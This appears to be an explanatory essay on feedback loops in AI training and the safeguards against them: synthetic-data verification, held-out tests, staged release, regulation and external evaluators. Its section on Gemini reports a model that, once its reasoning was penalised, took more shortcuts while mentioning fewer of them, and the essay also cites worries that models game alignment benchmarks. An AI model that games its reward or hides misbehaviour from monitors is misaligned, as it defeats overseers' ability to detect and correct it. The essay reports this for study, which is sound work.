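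*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), by Yunzhen Feng, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, analyses a simple classifier that learns from synthetic labels. Let p be the share of labels that are wrong, R the share of right labels that the verifier keeps, and W the share of wrong labels that it keeps. Right labels outnumber wrong ones in the selected data if

(1 − p)R > pW

With unlimited data, the classifier learns the task perfectly if the verifier keeps more right labels than wrong ones, and fails completely if it keeps more wrong ones. A verifier that keeps 80% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones is good enough even when 60% of the labels are wrong, because the right labels it keeps make up 32% of the original set (0.4 × 0.8) and the wrong ones make up 24% (0.6 × 0.4).

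Feng and colleagues found that 10 million unchecked examples trained a model that did worse than the one that generated them. The turning point came at a verifier quality of about 0.6, where 0.5 means choosing at random, so the verifier did not have to be excellent in practice either.

That work concerns a single round. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied many rounds with a biased verifier. In their mathematical model, the developer estimates the numbers in a linear formula from a little real data, then uses the estimate to generate synthetic data. The verifier has its own values for these numbers and accepts any example close enough to what those values predict. The developer then refits the formula to the accepted examples and repeats the process.

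One round of filtering with a verifier can help, because rejecting odd examples removes some of the random error caused by having so little real data. It also pulls the model's estimate towards the verifier's belief. Yi and colleagues prove that the distance between the two tends to shrink by a constant factor each round, apart from random error, which disappears as the number of accepted examples grows. The loop gain is below one, but the model converges on the verifier's belief, whether or not it is correct. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence but doesn't change the end point.

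In the example of the town's heights, suppose the true average is 170 cm, the model's estimate from a small sample is 165, and the verifier's estimate is 172. If each round halves the gap between the two estimates, the model's moves to 168.5, 170.25, 171.1 and 171.6, and eventually approaches 172. Its error falls from 5 cm to 0.25 cm in two rounds, then climbs back towards 2 cm. The developer would ideally stop after the second round, but can't tell this from the verifier's acceptance rate, which rises every round.

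Yi and colleagues also ran the loop on images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on only 500 real images, then had a verifier choose the most realistic tenth of its output for each digit, for 40 rounds. The best model scored 21.2 on a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Quality collapsed when they ran the loop without a verifier.

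The strongest verifier was trained on the 60,000 real images, 120 times as many as the generator, so much of the improvement came indirectly from real data. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the model stopped improving early or got worse. The verifier also rejected too many hard-to-draw digits. In a system that people rely on, a bias like this could remove the rare cases that verification is supposed to protect.

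In a third test, a small language model wrote news summaries and the verifier picked those closest to human-written ones. Scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while the unfiltered model stayed near its starting score for all 15 rounds. Few verifiers in practical use have human-written answers to compare against, as this one did.

The amount of data matters as well as its quality. *Spend Wisely* (2025) trained models on mathematical reasoning with examples that a reward model had selected. With the same number of examples each round, performance first improved and then fell. Doubling the number each round gave a steadier rise, though some models still declined after very long training.

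Verification is easy for code and mathematics, where software can run the program or check the proof. For advice, history or medicine, it requires experts or a judge model, which may give higher ratings to answers like its own. Verification also doesn't address the other three routes. For example, checking synthetic text provides no information about the loans a lender refused.

### Tests that stay independent

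A fixed test checks the trained model, unlike the safeguards so far, which all act on the training data. The developer sets questions aside, never trains on them, and tests each new version on the same set. This can catch an error however it arose, provided that the questions cover it and the reference answers don't come from the model.

A test gradually loses its independence as developers use it to make choices. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions, each of which would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run, and tries each on 1,000 questions. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the best of the twenty will typically score about 82.4%. That version is no better than the others, and its score is about 2.4 points too high. A company that releases a version every five hours would use its test about 1,750 times a year.

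The problem may be smaller than this suggests when people do the choosing. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models scored 3 to 15 percentage points lower on one and 11 to 14 lower on the other, but those that did best on the old tests still did best on the new ones. The researchers attributed the lower scores to slightly harder pictures, and found little sign that reuse had spoiled the tests. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) also showed that a test can be reused far more times if software reveals the test score only when it differs clearly from the training score, and adds a little random noise.

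Reinforcement learning puts much more pressure on a test than a researcher does when choosing between models. Yang and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks go out of date quickly and human evaluation cannot keep up, so self-improving systems need automated evaluation to steer each cycle. That is probably true, but because this evaluation is part of the loop, the developer also needs a separate one that has no effect on training. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders have difficulty telling whether companies' training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks the companies report.

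A frozen older model helps explain a change in the score. If the old and new versions both do worse on this month's questions, the questions have probably become harder, and if only the new version does, the training is the likely cause. The comparison requires little more than computing time, but it fails when the new version has shaped the answers used for scoring. In the house-price simulation, a frozen first model would look worse every month, even if its estimates were closer to what buyers would have paid on their own.

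Keeping some cases free of the model's influence avoids this. The nursery chain could send one in every hundred Tarrow pears to a randomly chosen district. If it sells 10,000 a year, about 100 trees would go to districts the model did not pick, and the survivors in cold districts would reveal the mistake after one hard winter. Some of the trees would die. A lender doing the same would have some loans go unpaid, and a hospital could not ethically withhold treatment from patients at risk of sepsis just to improve its records.

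### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give Google's account of a training run in which developers accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning, which made the monitor part of the reward signal.

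According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

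If the features of the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, shortcuts increased by 26%, even though a count of suspicious words would have suggested a great improvement. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80.

In a comparable run that excluded the reasoning from the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty suppressed those mentions. Both runs were small and neither was part of a released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other training. Google uses the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This means developers who see a model describe misbehaviour in its reasoning cannot directly train it to stop doing so, but they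 can still penalise the shortcut itself if they find it in the finished work.

### Staged release, rollback and the case against delay

A developer can give a new version to 1% of users first. If the product has 10 million users, a fault that affects one user in 10,000 should appear for about ten people in the trial, and the other 99% of users never encounter it. The GPT-4o update passed such a trial because the trial measured user approval, which the update had been trained to increase, so the developer also needs to measure something the model wasn't trained to increase.

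A small trial also cannot show how the feedback loop will behave at full scale. If 70% of home buyers who see a price estimate follow it, feedback strength is about 0.7 after a full release. In a trial with 1% of buyers, it is about 0.007, so any error fed back into the system will vanish almost at once. A two-day trial of any size will miss harm that takes months to appear.

A developer who kept the old weights can quickly roll back a bad version, but rollback does not remove the ratings that version received, the pages people wrote with it or the beliefs they took from it. A developer who labels each training example with the version that influenced it can at least exclude examples influenced by the withdrawn version from later training.

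Releasing less often would leave more time for these checks but delay corrections. A correction that arrives at a random moment waits three months on average if releases come every six months, and three and a half days if they come weekly. If a mistake about drug doses harms ten people a day, the longer wait would harm nearly 900 more people. The updating-speed threshold of Acemoglu and colleagues favours slow systems, but it comes from a model in which no new evidence arrives.

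Developers can reduce the conflict by separating urgent corrections from learning. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt within hours, before it had restored the older weights. A developer can also block a dangerous answer or supply the right fact from a file. These repairs are easy to inspect and undo, and developers can test changes learned from millions of reactions more slowly. Quick repairs suit known mistakes, but a bias that nobody has noticed still has to wait for the slower tests.

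### Rules in the European Union and the United States

The EU AI Act is unusual in naming feedback loops. Article 15(4) applies to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, if they continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and address any such loops with suitable measures.

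The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament and the Council backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, no company has yet had to comply, so there is no evidence yet of whether the article works.

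The EU AI Act's rule on feedback loops fits best where a lender's or employer's decisions become the next training data. It sets no limit on loop gain and requires no specific test, so standards bodies and regulators have to define "as far as possible". It does not cover most ordinary chatbots, because they are not high-risk systems. Lawyers could also dispute whether a frozen model "continues to learn" if its maker replaces it with a retrained version twice a year.

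The maker of a medical device normally needs new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change. Since Congress amended the law in December 2022, a company can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application, describing the particular changes it wants to make. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The agency published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA has already authorised devices with such plans.

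A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes the company intends to make. The second sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the system, and test and release each change, including the results a new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together. A maker of sepsis software might propose to retrain once a year and require each version to find at least 85% of cases in a test set that the training team never sees. A change outside the plan, such as predicting a different illness, would generally need a new application.

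This is close to the staged testing of drugs, adapted to a product that changes. Companies have to do much of the work before they know what they will learn, and a plan can't anticipate every fault. A required score is also unreliable when the records behind it are misleading. For example, if doctors acted on the software's earlier warnings and prevented the illness, the yearly test set will list those patients as false alarms unless the plan says how to handle them.

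The EU has also updated its liability rules with a directive that treats software as a product, which member countries must apply from 9 December 2026. When deciding whether a product was defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. As with steamboats, this gives companies a reason to look for errors but no method for finding them.

### Incident reports

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. For high-risk systems, the usual deadline will be 15 days, or ten if someone has died. A California law in force since January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The public AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, also covers smaller failures.

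Reporting takes little effort compared with the harm it might prevent, and it can reveal an error from any route, but only if somebody recognises an incident. A model that gets one point worse at identifying male nurses each round never causes an obvious incident, and each affected person sees only one disappointing answer. Pilots report near misses partly because they can expect to avoid a penalty, but AI laws mostly require companies to report after serious harm or danger, when they have the most to lose.

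### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, were getting access like that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. METR can publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

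Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. It wants evaluators who are experts in testing advanced models, including how those tests can go wrong, and who hold no equity in the company they assess.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot check it.

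The arrangement still allowed open disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews. That is roughly half a year of one person's work on how fast models improve. Checking whether user ratings are slowly making a model more sycophantic would be a separate project that would need access to the training data and several successive versions of the model.

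In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, some of whose employees share its office building, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR itself disclosed the ties. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, apart from free use of its models, which answers part of the complaint but not the point about authority. The National Transportation Safety Board can investigate an airline without its consent, whereas METR was there by agreement. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.
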